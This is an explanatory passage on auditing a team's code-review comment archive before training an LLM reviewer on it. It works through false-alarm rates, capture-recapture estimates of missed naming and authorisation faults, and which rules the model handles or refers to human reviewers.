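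People who receive referrals also have to deal with false alarms, which make up a larger share of referrals when faults are rare. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* estimates that 12% of a model's rejections would be of correct code if 30% of programs were faulty, rising to 35% if only 10% were faulty. These estimates are for reviews in which the model also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Asking for a verdict alone produced fewer false alarms. Someone who has to check many false alarms may start approving referrals without reading them.

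### An audit of one archive

Suppose the team with 1,000 changes audits its archive before training a model on it. The auditors don't know the true figures, which were 200 naming violations, 10 authorisation faults and no licence violations that reached a reviewer.

The auditors first read all 290 comments in the archive. They set aside 140 that report no fault, such as thanks and replies, but list the questions among them separately in case one points to a rule. Centellas-Claros and colleagues rejected about the same share of their sample. Of the remaining 150 comments, 144 are about names and six are about authorisation. The auditors also go through the team's documents, past incidents and automatic checks, where they find the licence rule, which no comment mentions.

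Next, two reviewers who haven't seen the old comments independently check 100 random changes for naming violations. One finds 18 and the other finds 16, with 14 in common, which gives 20 different violations and an estimated total of about 21. A random sample of 100 would contain only about one authorisation fault, so the reviewers also check all 50 changes that display customer data. They find eight and seven faults there, with six in common, which gives nine different faults and an estimated total of about nine. Both have missed the same subtle fault, so the estimate wrongly suggests that they have found everything.

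The original reviewers had commented on 14 of the 20 naming violations in the sample, or 70%, so the auditors can correct the count from 144 comments to an estimated 206 violations. Because the sample is small, the true comment probability could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would put the total between about 170 and 300. The authorisation figure needs no weighting, because the reviewers checked every change that the rule applies to.

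Nine of the violations the auditors found had received no comment, so they asked the original reviewers about each one. Four were bad names in temporary test code, which the reviewers had deliberately let pass. The reviewers hadn't noticed the other two bad names or any of the three authorisation faults. The auditors added an exception for temporary test code to the naming rule and labelled the other five as violations. They also asked the reviewers which faults would make them block a change, and all the reviewers ranked authorisation far above naming.

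The auditors then decide what the model may do with each rule:

| Rule | Comments | Estimated violations | Meaning of silence | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 144 | 170 to 300 | Often a deliberate exception | Comments, except on temporary test code |
| Authorisation | 6 | At least 9 | Reviewers missed the fault | Comments, and refers every change that displays customer data |
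| Licence | 0 | None reached reviewers | A program had already checked | Leaves the rule to the program, and refers the change if the program didn't run |

If each reviewer spends 15 minutes on a change, the second review takes about 73 hours, allowing for the overlap between the 50 customer-data changes and the random sample. That is a lot of time for three rules, although reviewers could check many more in the same reading. The audit would still miss a rule that appears in no comment, document or program and that no reviewer thinks to mention.

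For every 1,000 changes the team submits, the referrals add about 50 to the reviewers' work. For those changes, reviewers use a short checklist and record how they tested the authorisation check, whether it passed or failed. The next audit will have a verdict on every change that displays customer data, whereas this one had only six complaints.
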